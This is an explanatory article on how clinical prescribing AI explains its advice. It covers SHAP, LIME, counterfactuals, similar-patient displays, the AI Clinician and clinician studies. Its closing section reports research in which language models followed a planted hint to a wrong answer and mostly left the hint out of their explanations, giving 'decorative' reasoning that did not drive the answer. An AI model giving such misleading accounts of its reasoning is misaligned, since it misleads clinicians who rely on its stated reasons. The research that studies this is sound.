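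Researchers can use a different kind of model to try to estimate causal effects from patient records. *Utilizing deep learning-based causal inference to explore vancomycin's impact* (Kang and Kang, 2024) used both prediction models and a causal model on data from 1,318 intensive care patients with positive blood cultures. Vancomycin was the second most important input in one of the two best prediction models and the fourth in the other. The causal model estimated that vancomycin raised the probability of needing continuous kidney replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, by 7.7 percentage points on average. The estimate was 4.9 points for one example patient and 11.5 for another. But only 41 patients needed the therapy, 13 of whom had received vancomycin, and the model had no data on blood levels of the drug. Kang and Kang say that establishing causality would still take a randomised trial.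 Individual estimates from so few cases are too unreliable to show prescribers.

The wording beside the chart can distinguish what raised the model's estimate from what raises the patient's risk. "The model's estimate is higher partly because the patient is receiving piperacillin-tazobactam" is accurate, while "Piperacillin-tazobactam raises this patient's risk by 10 points" is a causal claim that the model can't support. A link to the trial evidence would help the doctor more than a longer chart.

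### How software estimates SHAP values

Two inputs have four combinations, and each added input doubles that number. Iida and colleagues started with 23 candidate variables for their models of vancomycin kidney injury, which would make about 8.4 million combinations. Running every combination of the 57 predictors in the Florida overdose model would be impossible.

Software therefore takes shortcuts. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, runs the model on a sample of the combinations and estimates the attributions from the results. Since most models can't run with an input missing, it fills each gap with values from a set of background records, which serve as the reference patients, and averages the outputs. TreeSHAP uses the structure of tree-based models such as XGBoost to calculate attributions much faster.

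Sampling can still be slow. Hwang and colleagues used 100 background records and up to 1,024 combinations for each person in a loan dataset, so each explanation needed as many as 102,400 model inputs. Explanations for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. That would take half of the 20 seconds assumed for the prescribing doctor, so a hospital might have to compute the explanations before the ward round.

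How a team prepares its data can also change the chart. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), sorting a numeric input into three bands shifted about 5% of the total attribution, which was enough to reorder inputs in the middle of the ranking but never at the top. Replacing a creatinine value with "normal" or "raised", as in the worked example, is the same kind of simplification.

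### Correlated laboratory values

When laboratory results rise and fall together, as they often do, it isn't clear what leaving one out should mean. Suppose a model uses creatinine and ignores urea, another waste product that usually rises with it, and a raised creatinine increases the model's estimate from 10% to 20%.

Interventional SHAP fills in missing inputs from the background records, ignoring the patient's other values. It gives creatinine 10 points and urea none. Conditional SHAP, as *DynSHAP* (2026) describes it, predicts the missing inputs from those that are present. If urea and creatinine always rise together, a raised urea is enough to infer a raised creatinine, so each gets 5 points. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

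*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) calls interventional values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". A display for a pharmacist who checks inputs should generally use interventional values. With conditional values, the chart might give urea 5 points, but when the pharmacist corrects a wrong urea result, the estimate doesn't change.

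Interventional SHAP tests the model on patients who could not exist. It might combine this patient's raised creatinine with a normal kidney filtration estimate from someone else, even though laboratories calculate that estimate from creatinine. The model was not trained on such records, so its output for them may be meaningless. Treating creatinine, urea and the filtration estimate as a single factor called "kidney function" avoids most of these combinations and shortens the chart.

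Correlation also makes rankings unstable when a hospital retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can include every input, be faithful to the model and stay stable under retraining all at once. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, chance during training decides which one the model weights more heavily, so equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must therefore change when the model does. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability.

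Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the SHAP results. This reduced reversals to below 1%, but it shows interchangeable inputs as tied. A team that does this should also average the models' predictions, because otherwise the screen would show one model's estimate with an explanation based on all of them.

### LIME and attention weights

LIME, the other common attribution method, approximates the model with a simpler one that is accurate only for patients similar to the real patient. It generates many such patients, runs the model on each, gives more weight to those closest to the real patient, and fits a linear equation to the results. It presents the equation's coefficients as the explanation.

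LIME's numbers for the invented patient depend on how "close" is defined. Suppose LIME gives full weight to the patient's own combination of factors, a quarter to a patient who differs in one factor, and a sixteenth to a patient who differs in both. The best-fitting equation then gives creatinine 18 points and the drug 13. With equal weights for all four combinations, the numbers are 15 and 10, the same as SHAP's. As the neighbourhood shrinks, they approach 20 and 15, which are the falls from removing each factor on its own.

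With the unequal weights, the two numbers add up to 31 points, not 25. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that LIME's values need not sum to the difference from the baseline, which makes it hard to check whether an explanation is complete. The values also vary with the random sample of invented patients, especially where real patients are scarce.

Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, found another weakness when they applied both methods to a model of arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. The model concerns a treatment side effect, not a drug decision. The same four inputs appeared among LIME's top five for more than 99% of 3,670 patients, so clinicians would have seen almost the same reasons for everyone. Two of the four recorded only that information was missing, such as whether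 the patient had diabetes.

Certain neural networks, including those behind language models, use attention weights to combine information from many items, such as a patient's past prescriptions and test results. At each step, the weights set how much of each item goes into the mixture. They are tempting to display because the network already computes them.

However, an item with a large weight may have little influence. An item with a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.07 to the mixture, while one with a weight of 0.3 and a value of 0.9 adds 0.27. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether an item raised or lowered the risk, and they don't measure a difference from any reference patient. Most networks have many layers of attention, and later layers work on information that earlier ones have mixed. A heat map of attention can help a developer look for faults,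 but it shouldn't appear on a prescriber's screen as the reasons for a dose.

### Why methods disagree on the same patient

The invented patient's drug has now received several different numbers, all from the same model:

| Calculation | Creatinine | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, no reference patient receives the drug | 15 | 10 |
| SHAP, half of them receive it | 17.5 | 5 |
| SHAP, all of them receive it | 20 | 0 |
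| LIME, with the unequal weights above | 18 | 13 |
| Removing one factor at a time | 20 | 15 |

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, including the reference, how absent inputs are treated, and which patients count as nearby. They argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which method is correct until someone has specified what the numbers should measure. That is persuasive for the differences in this table, none of which is an arithmetic error, but it doesn't excuse differences that come from too few samples or a poor fit.

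With more inputs, the order of the reasons also changes from one attribution method to another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

### What clinicians did when explanations conflicted

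In the Australian interviews, Rahman and colleagues showed the 14 intensive care clinicians two cases from a tool that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Each screen listed the top three factors according to two explanation methods. In one case, the main factor from one method matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, and none of the other method's factors did. In the other case, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The alert was correct in both cases.

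The conflict didn't bother the clinicians much. Twelve said they would use an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. Six valued accurate predictions over accurate explanations, and three said different explanations could lead to the same decision. But seven wanted explanations that matched their own understanding of the patient, and one senior doctor favoured a method because "it fits with my ground truth". Clinicians who choose this way are selecting for plausibility, and could easily settle on the less faithful explanation.

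The finding may not carry over to prescribing. Clinicians respond to a deterioration alert in much the same way whatever the reason given, by going to see the patient. For the invented patient, the reason affects the next step. The pharmacist may ask for a new blood test if creatinine comes first, or suggest replacing the drug if the drug comes first. One of the doctors who didn't mind conflicting explanations still said, "I do not trust it to tell me what dose of drug to use". The study also included no wrong alerts, so it can't show whether conflicting explanations would help clinicians notice one.

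Showing two explanation methods side by side would leave clinicians, who have the least time, to resolve any disagreements between them. The design team should investigate those disagreements before launch and display one tested explanation.

### Checks a designer can run

The quickest way to check a SHAP explanation is to add all the attributions to the reference value. The total should equal the model's output, on the scale that the screen uses. If it doesn't, the software may have mixed log-odds with percentages, dropped some inputs or stopped sampling too early.

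The team should generate explanations for the same patients several times, using different random samples, and count how often the top reasons change. Hwang and colleagues did this with the trained model held fixed and found that explanations could change even when the model's predictions were confident. For one neural network on loan data, the leading input differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. On two smaller datasets, one of them about diabetes, the usual leading input stayed first in 96–97% of runs.

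Explanations were less consistent for the radiotherapy model than for the diabetes one. Umbrico and colleagues ran SHAP with five different sets of 30 background records, and two explanations of the same patient shared, on average, about six of their top ten inputs. LIME's reruns shared about eight, probably partly because LIME tends to list the same inputs for every patient.

Fixing the random seed would make the screen show the same reasons every time, but would not make them more accurate. A larger background set is a better remedy. Summarising the background set as a few typical patients is riskier. In the loan data, this kind of summary made the results more stable, but in 78% to 90% of comparisons the top three inputs differed markedly from those calculated with the full training data.

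Some clinical models can rank their inputs stably. In *Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning*, the patient's condition on admission remained the most important input in every resampled dataset. But that result is about importance across all patients, and the ranking on a prescriber's screen has to be stable for each patient.

Running a second explainer, such as LIME, on the same patients can reveal a mistake in the set-up if both methods use comparable references. Umbrico and colleagues also counted how often each input appeared in the rules their model had applied to a patient. SHAP's top five inputs overlapped with the top five from this count more than LIME's did. Agreement between methods is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because they can share a fault, such as testing the model on impossible patients.

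A deletion test checks whether an explanation is faithful. If it is, replacing the inputs it ranks highest should change the model's output more than replacing inputs at random. Umbrico and colleagues replaced the top input with another patient's value, then the top two, and so on up to ten, and measured how far the probability of the original prediction fell. The fall averaged 38 percentage points with SHAP's ranking, 30 with the count of rules, 23 with LIME's ranking and 4 with a random order.

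The test favors SHAP, as Umbrico and colleagues acknowledge, because SHAP's values come from the same kind of replacement. Swapping values between patients can also create implausible records. The test uses only the ranking of the contributions, so it can't detect errors in their sizes. A chart that gave the invented patient's creatinine 24 points and the drug 1 point would score the same as the correct one.

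A team can avoid some of these problems by testing the explainer on a transparent model, where the team can see directly how much each input matters. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports such a test, though on screening data rather than prescribing data. Kernel SHAP's agreement with the true ranking rose from 0.72 with 25 samples to 0.87 with 500, where 1 is perfect. LIME stayed near 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and it misidentified roughly half of the ten strongest inputs.

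The team should base the display on the test results. If two reasons keep swapping ranks, the display can list them unranked, or merge them if they measure the same thing. If the top reasons do no better than random ones in a deletion test, the team should leave out the chart and show the patient's current values with their dates, which a pharmacist can at least check.

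## Showing alternatives, similar patients and what would change the advice

An attribution explains an estimate the model has already made. A prescriber may also want to know what would change the estimate, which other treatments are possible, how similar patients fared and how uncertain the estimate is, and each of these needs a separate calculation.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the patient's data or treatment that would change the model's output. Suppose the software warns the doctor whenever the estimated risk of kidney injury reaches 25%. The invented patient's estimated risk is 35%, so the doctor gets a warning. The estimate would be 20% without piperacillin-tazobactam or 15% with normal creatinine, so either change would remove the warning.

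With two inputs, software can try every change, but with dozens it has to search. A common method, which *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) describes, looks for an altered patient who makes this total as small as possible:

weight × (model's output for the altered patient − desired output)² + distance from the real patient

The first term pushes the output toward the target, and the second keeps the altered patient similar to the real one.

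The distance has to put years, laboratory values and drug orders on one scale, which can lead to absurd results. Suppose a fuller version of the model also uses age, the invented patient is 74, and the estimate would be 24% at age 64. If the software counts 15 years as one unit of distance and stopping a drug as one unit, making the patient ten years younger is a distance of 0.67 and stopping the drug is a distance of 1. Both changes remove the warning, so the software picks the smaller one and displays "There would be no warning if this patient were 64." This describes the model correctly but is useless to the doctor. *FCx* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a job applicant would have to become younger.

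An unconstrained search for changes that would alter the advice can also return a creatinine level lower than any living person has. Like interventional SHAP, it can also combine laboratory values that could not occur together.

*Fair Recourse for All* (2026) lists the usual requirements for a counterfactual: it should change the output, use realistic values, stay close to the original with few changes, and involve only things the user can alter. For a prescribing display, designers could lock age and medical history, change linked laboratory values together, and search only among orders a doctor can write. *PACE* (2026) found a trade-off between making suggestions realistic and making them change the output, so a restricted search will sometimes find nothing. The screen should then show that no available order would remove the warning.

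A doctor can't simply make a patient's creatinine normal either, but that counterfactual is useful to a pharmacist who suspects a laboratory error, because it shows that a corrected result would remove the warning.

Repeated measurements are harder to handle. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025) found that small random variations in the data greatly altered the counterfactuals that several methods produced. They also point out that treatment unfolds over time. A counterfactual that lowers only yesterday's noon creatinine doesn't correspond to any treatment.

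Estimating what would happen to a patient if their treatment changed takes a causal model, a step that *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* leaves out because such models are difficult to build. *RealAC* (2025) credits counterfactuals with more causal insight than SHAP or LIME, which is too generous when the model has only learned to predict outcomes from past records. A counterfactual may mislead a doctor about the benefit of stopping piperacillin-tazobactam even more than a SHAP chart would, because it sounds like an instruction.

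### Short if-then rules

Anchors is a method from the researchers who created LIME. It looks for a short rule that the patient meets and that nearly always leads to the same model output, whatever the other inputs are. The software generates many altered patients who meet a candidate rule, varies everything else about them and runs the model. It then calculates two numbers:

precision = share of the altered patients meeting the rule who get the same output

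coverage = share of all patients who meet the rule

The search adds conditions until precision reaches a chosen level, often 95%, and favours rules with wide coverage.

Suppose half of the altered patients have raised creatinine and, independently, half receive piperacillin-tazobactam. The rule "creatinine is raised" has a precision of only 50%, because the model warns about patients who also receive the drug (predicted risk 35%) but not about those who don't (20%). Adding "and the patient receives piperacillin-tazobactam" raises precision to 100%, and the rule then covers 25% of the altered patients. This longer rule makes clear that the warning depends on the combination, which separate SHAP bars for creatinine and the drug do not show.

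However, the rule doesn't show how large the risk is, since it could cover one patient with a 26% risk and another with an 80% risk. To explain a dose, designers first have to divide doses into categories such as "reduce" and "keep". Patients close to a cut-off tend to get long rules that apply to few other patients.

A clinician could easily read "95% precision" as a 95% chance of kidney injury, when it only measures how consistently the model gives the same output. They might also assume that patients who don't meet the rule are safe, although other combinations may also trigger the warning. The doctors who rejected a simplified rule in the ventilator mock-up similarly worried about false understanding. Anchors are probably more useful to a team checking its model before launch, because a pharmacist can quickly spot a rule that makes no clinical sense.

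### Similar past patients

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of 30,398 intensive care patients with suspected sepsis. The researchers corrupted half of these records and trained a neural network to restore the originals. The network turns each patient's condition into a list of numbers, and patients with similar conditions get similar lists. For a new patient, the software finds the 100 closest matches and counts their treatments and outcomes.

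The result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Treatment | Similar patients who received it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids only | 45 | 9 (20%) |
| Vasopressor only | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Both | 12 | 5 (42%) |
| Neither | 3 | 0 (0%) |

Ranking these treatments by mortality would put "neither" first based on only three patients. With so few patients, the true death rate could be as high as 70%. The researchers' interactive display made no recommendation when fewer than 10 of the 100 patients had received a given plan. This rule is sensible, but it frustrated some doctors because there was often too little data on the plans they were considering.

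Doctors tend to give both treatments to the sickest patients, so the 42% doesn't show that giving both is harmful. This is called confounding by indication, and it can also make doing nothing look good. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) includes an example screen that recommends stopping fluids and weaning the patient off all vasopressors, because similar patients on this plan had the lowest mortality. Doctors withdraw these treatments when patients are recovering, which probably explains much of the difference.

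Similar-patient displays also don't show what counts as "similar". The network may match patients on dozens of measurements but leave out something a doctor would notice at the bedside, such as how ill someone looks.

In a think-aloud study, Sivaraman and colleagues watched 25 doctors in specialist training use several of these displays on complex sepsis cases. In four cases, doctors dropped a plan after seeing that few earlier clinicians had chosen it. Showing doctors how rarely a plan was chosen could prevent mistakes, but it could also discourage them from making an unusual decision that was right.

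Another display listed how the patient differed from the closest matches. It flagged one patient's history of heart valve disease, and four of the five doctors who saw this looked into it, decided the problem had resolved and concluded she could tolerate more fluid. The researchers saw no sign that a list of features the patient shared with the matches influenced the doctors. A display with little space should therefore show the differences first.

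### How the AI Clinician scores treatments

The AI Clinician, which Nagendran and colleagues used in the prescribing experiment described earlier, recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it with reinforcement learning, a way of finding which sequence of actions earns the highest total reward (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*).

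They divided 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups, or states, using 48 variables. They sorted doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, including zero, which gives 25 combinations. For each state and combination, they counted how often patients moved to each state next. The model's reward is 100 points if the patient is alive at 90 days and minus 100 if the patient dies.

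The treatment value, or Q-value, of a combination is the average score that the model expects after using it:

value of a treatment = average over possible next states of (points on arrival + 0.99 × value of the next state)

The model calculates the value of the next state as if the patient will get its top-scoring treatment in every later block. If doctors plan to follow the advice once and then choose later treatments themselves, the value no longer reflects the care the patient will get.

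The factor of 0.99 shrinks distant rewards, so a patient certain to survive a stay of 14 more blocks has a value of only about 87. Without the factor, a value of 60 would mean an 80% chance of survival and a 20% chance of death, since 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. With it, a clinician can't convert a value into a survival chance without knowing how long the stay will last. A display should show estimated survival, or at least avoid presenting the value as a percentage.

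These values can only come from treatments that doctors have given. The developers excluded transitions that appeared fewer than five times. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states, 5% or fewer had received it.

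Past practice also creates confounding. Within one state, doctors may have given more vasopressor to patients who looked worse in ways the 48 variables don't capture. The model would then score vasopressors too low. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that standard tests can reward a model for closely imitating past care, including habits that had no therapeutic purpose.

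The AI Clinician's developers estimated that its policy was worth 84.5 points, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians' actual treatment. Their method gives most weight to patients whose doctors did what the model recommends. Critics found that on this kind of test, giving no drugs could outscore the clinicians. Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the model, explain in their reply that such a policy is judged only on the healthiest patients, and that their model can't benefit in the same way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. The reply addresses that bias but doesn't show that the values are free of confounding. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), an audit of similar models on a stroke registry, cites data in which some treatments outnumbered others by up to 6,400 to 1, an imbalance that makes this kind of test unreliable even without confounding. The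 developers describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that is far from ready to recommend doses for patients.

### Why explaining the state doesn't explain the dose

The AI Clinician assigns the patient to a state, then looks up the best-scoring treatment for that state. For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues retrained the system on newer records and added SHAP charts. They trained a separate model for each state to predict whether a patient belonged there, and used SHAP to explain that prediction.

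A chart like this shows why the patient is in, say, state 412. The AI recommends vasopressors over fluid because of the 25 treatment values for that state, which the chart leaves out. If the developers changed the points for survival, the recommended dose could change while the chart stayed the same.

One clinician who saw low blood urea on the chart asked why it would lead to starting fluids rather than vasopressors, which the chart couldn't show. To explain the dose, a display would have to compare the recommended treatment with the main alternatives and show how many patients in that state received each one and how they fared. Even then, confounding could account for the differences in outcomes.

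### What 24 clinicians did with the advice

Sivaraman and colleagues then tested the retrained system with 15 senior intensive care physicians, six advanced practice providers and three doctors in specialist training, all from one US academic hospital system. Each thought aloud while choosing whether to increase, decrease or maintain the fluid and vasopressor doses for four patients from past records.

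The patients came in random order, but the four display conditions always came in the same order:

1. No AI.
2. A recommendation in text.
3. The recommendation with a SHAP chart of the five inputs that most influenced the patient's state.
4. The recommendation with five treatments ranked by value, coloured by how often doctors had given each one.

The researchers chose cases in which the AI recommended something other than the most common treatment. They couldn't choose cases based on whether the AI's recommendation was correct, because nobody knows the best treatment for these patients.

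On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with text alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. The ranked treatments raised these ratings by 0.75 and 0.67 points, but neither increase was statistically significant. Clinicians' confidence in their own decisions didn't differ significantly between the conditions. They found cases harder with the ranked treatments than with no AI.

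Their decisions changed much less than their ratings. They chose the AI's full recommendation about 42% of the time in each AI condition and 33% of the time when they hadn't seen it, a difference of two decisions in 24.

From the recordings, the researchers identified four ways of using the advice:

- **Ignore (7 clinicians).** The AI never meaningfully influenced their decisions, although it sometimes made them more or less confident.
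- **Negotiate (12).** They accepted parts of the advice and changed others. For example, one agreed with a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first.
- **Consider (3).** They either took the whole recommendation, usually when they were unsure, or rejected it.
- **Rely (2).** They accepted at least part of the advice in every decision.

A simple count of how often doctors agree with the AI would miss most of the negotiation, because it would group a doctor who takes the fluid advice but delays the vasopressor with one who never read the screen.

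The fixed order is a serious weakness. Clinicians always saw the SHAP chart after the plain text, so familiarity with the system could explain some of the higher ratings. The last display combined treatment values with doctors' past choices, so it's impossible to tell which mattered. Because the cases were chosen for disagreement, the agreement rates don't apply to ordinary patients. Without a correct answer, the study can't show whether negotiating led to better treatment than ignoring the AI. Eleven clinicians said they wanted to examine the patient or use ultrasound, which they couldn't do in the study.

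In a later simulation, reported in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive care doctors saw both safe and unsafe AI recommendations. Each appeared with four explanations at once, including similar training examples and the difference in treatment values. The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times, against 704 when it was safe), but almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The study was too small to rule out a difference in attention to the explanations.

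### One recommendation or several

A ranked list seems to suit doctors who negotiate, but a larger experiment didn't find that it helped them. Sivaraman and colleagues randomised 228 US critical care physicians to one of three types of advice on complex sepsis cases. The advice came from the 100 most similar patients. Five experts had rated every possible treatment, and the researchers counted how often physicians chose one with the top rating:

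| Advice shown | Chose a top-rated treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The physicians' choices differed significantly only between showing a single recommendation and showing options to avoid. No type of advice was significantly better than none. Physicians given a single recommendation did far better than the advice itself. When the advice was poor, they more often chose a similar plan, for example by keeping the recommended fluid and changing the vasopressor. But they were drawn to the exact recommendation about as strongly when it was poor as when it was good.

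In an earlier test on 6,928 patients, the AI's advice had scored higher than the treatment their doctors gave. But its advantage shrank significantly for the patients doctors would most want help with, those with abnormal results in many organ systems and those whose possible treatments varied widely.

In a trial without AI, physicians were more likely to depart from a patient's existing plan when they saw more than one alternative. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 physicians two cases, one of them a request for more opioids for back pain. Physicians chose an alternative in 44% of decisions when they saw one, and in 62% when they saw two or more. Showing three or four alternatives instead of two made no further difference. Part of the increase could come simply from having more alternatives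 to pick, since someone choosing at random would pick an alternative half the time with one on the list and two-thirds of the time with two.

The trials measured different things. Altinger and colleagues made sure that every alternative was appropriate. The sepsis model often listed poor treatments, and some physicians were frustrated when it gave opposing options similar confidence. A list of alternatives is therefore safest when a clinician has checked that each one is acceptable. If the options come straight from a model, it is better to show one recommendation first and the others on request.

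### Calibrated probabilities and dose intervals

A team could check the invented patient's 35% risk estimate against 200 past patients with similar estimates. If the model is well calibrated, about 70 of them will have developed kidney injury. If only 40 did, the real frequency is 20%, and the team should recalibrate the model, for example by fitting a curve that converts its estimates to the frequencies seen in recent local patients.

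Good calibration overall can hide errors in subgroups. Suppose a model estimates a 35% risk of kidney injury for each of 200 patients, 100 from surgery and 100 from general medicine. If half of the surgical patients and a fifth of the general medicine patients develop it, the overall rate is exactly 35%, but the estimate was too low for the first group and too high for the second.

Even a well-calibrated estimate has a margin of error, and how much that margin matters depends on the decision. In the earlier example, a blood test was worthwhile above a risk of 12.5% and a new antibiotic above 40%. If the interval around the 35% estimate runs from 28% to 38%, the doctor should order the test and keep the current antibiotic. If it runs from 15% to 60%, the test is still justified, but whether to change the antibiotic is unclear because the interval includes the 40% threshold.

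When the AI recommends a dose, the display should show an interval for the result that the clinician is trying to control. In the earlier vancomycin example, 2,000 mg a day gave an exposure of 500 mg·h/L at a clearance of 4 litres an hour. If the 90% interval for that clearance runs from 3 to 5, the interval for exposure runs from 400 to 667, which exceeds the top of the 400 to 600 target range. Lowering the dose would push the bottom of the interval below 400. No dose can keep the whole interval on target, because the highest plausible clearance is 1.67 times the lowest, while the top of the target range is only 1.5 times the bottom.

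The display should recommend measuring the blood level again in this case. If the new result narrows the clearance estimate to between 3.6 and 4.4, the same dose gives an exposure of 455 to 556, and the pharmacist can approve it. The team should also test the intervals on past patients. About nine in ten measured blood levels should fall inside their predicted 90% intervals.

### Too few similar cases, or an open choice

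A model can be unsure because it has seen too few similar patients, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty. It can also be unsure because the best available evidence doesn't favour either treatment, which clinicians call equipoise. A single "confidence: 50%" could mean either. If the model has seen too few similar patients, the doctor should put little weight on its recommendation and turn to guidelines or a specialist. If the evidence doesn't favour either treatment, the doctor can reasonably decide by side effects, convenience or the patient's wishes.

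In the invented sepsis table, too few patients received neither treatment to judge that option. Of the 45 patients given only fluids and the 40 given only a vasopressor, 20% died in each group. With groups this small, the true difference in death rates could be up to about 17 percentage points in either direction. The table therefore can't show whether the two treatments are equally good, even though the matching death rates make the choice look open.

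Doctors may not notice when a comparison includes too few patients to reveal a difference. In the think-aloud study by Sivaraman and colleagues, one display showed no significant difference in mortality between vasopressor options. A doctor concluded, "It sounds like you could have done anything here", and found this reassuring. The comparison used at most 100 similar patients, so "too few patients to tell" would have been a more accurate label.

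A display usually needs evidence from outside the model to show that more than one option is reasonable. For the invented patient, the ACORN trial provides it. The screen could read: "Estimated risk of kidney injury: 35%. In a randomised trial of short courses, kidney injury was similar with cefepime."

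## Showing a written rationale from a language model

Software usually uses a language model to write the rationale for an individual patient's advice, because the sentences have to be new each time. By contrast, a pharmacist could write a sentence about the cefepime trial once and show it for every similar patient. How much the language model's rationale can reveal about how the advice was reached depends on whether that model produced the advice itself, is describing another model's calculation, or is quoting published sources.

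### Where the sentences come from

In the simplest arrangement, one language model writes both the recommendation and the reasons for it. It produces text a word or part of a word at a time, and each new piece depends on the text so far. The reasons can therefore influence the recommendation only if they come first, as in step-by-step or chain-of-thought prompting, and even then they may not. In either order, the reasons are text the model generates, not a record of its calculation. A prescriber can check whether the facts and the pharmacology are right, but can't tell from the text whether those facts determined the dose.

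A language model can also put another model's attributions into words. Given the invented patient's SHAP values, it might write, "The estimate is higher mainly because creatinine is raised, and partly because of piperacillin-tazobactam." At best, this sentence is as faithful to the prediction model as the SHAP values are. But the language model could easily add that "the combination damages the kidney tubules", a mechanism that came from neither the prediction model nor SHAP. Software can check the numbers against the attributions, but an added mechanism is much harder to catch. When there are only two factors to report, a fixed sentence with blanks for their names and numbers would be safer.

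If the language model receives the prediction without the attributions, it cannot describe how the prediction was calculated. It can only write reasons a clinician might have for reaching the same conclusion.

Other systems use retrieval-augmented generation. They search guidelines, package inserts and drug references, add the passages they find to the language model's prompt, and link to those passages beside the answer. A pharmacist can follow the links to check whether a published source supports the advice, but the advice may not have come from that source, because the model also draws on what it learned in training. The system can also quote a source correctly on dosing in kidney disease while using the wrong patient's creatinine.

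### Testing whether the stated reasons drove the answer

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a rationale can be complete and correct without having caused the answer. To check whether it did, a tester has to change something and run the model again, as in the earlier creatinine check.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested the written reasoning of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each answer, it gave up to five reasoning steps, each quoting the words in the question that the step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

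The other 90% were not necessarily false. Suppose a model recommends a lower dose of vancomycin and gives two reasons, raised creatinine and low urine output. If a tester removes either one, the other still justifies the lower dose, so the recommendation may stay the same even if the model used both. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives a lower bound.

Removing steps lowered overall accuracy slightly, by 1 to 5 percentage points. The paper reports that doing so improved answers more often than it harmed them, but this comparison is misleading because the harm rate covers questions the model had first answered correctly, while the improvement rate covers only the few it had got wrong (eight for ChatGPT-5).

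The results of the test with hints are harder to dismiss. When an added line named a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A clinician would usually have read medical reasons for an answer that came from the hint. A prescription checker may have a similar weakness because its input includes the doctor's order, which suggests that the dose is right.

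In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 questions and had them list the clinical concepts behind each answer. When the researchers deleted a concept from the question, the answer changed 23.3% of the time. The figure was 31.1% for treatments and 19.2% for symptoms. Deletions changed wrong answers more often than right ones (39.8% against 21.2%).

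This test probably measures run-to-run variation in a model's answers as well as faithfulness. Scores were highest on questions where the answers already varied, and such answers will sometimes change by chance after a deletion. In the worked example, one of the "causal" concepts is DiGeorge syndrome, a diagnosis that the model inferred and that the case summary doesn't mention.

Bolla and colleagues also found that two models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average, while the concepts they listed overlapped by only 9%. They warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. The warning is sensible, but the 9% may understate how much the models' concepts overlap. Repeated runs of the same model overlapped by only 3% to 14%, so some mismatches may be different words for the same idea.

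In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) altered facts in medical questions by reversing the severity of a condition, negating a finding, or changing the patient's age or sex. When they replaced "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic" in one drug question, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and still recommended acetazolamide. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the written reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

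Two clinicians reviewed a sample of these edits and judged that nearly all of them left the original answer defensible, so keeping it was often reasonable. The fault was that the rationale didn't reflect the change in the patient. When the researchers removed or altered reasoning steps, accuracy hardly changed, although the models could still read the question and work out the answer again. The researchers call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't determine the answer. This is a weaker criticism than "unfaithful", because decorative text can still help a reader check the advice.

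*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more favourable results. It tests whether a model's explanations help other models predict how the first model will answer altered questions. The explanations helped on average, but some led all the other models to predict incorrectly.

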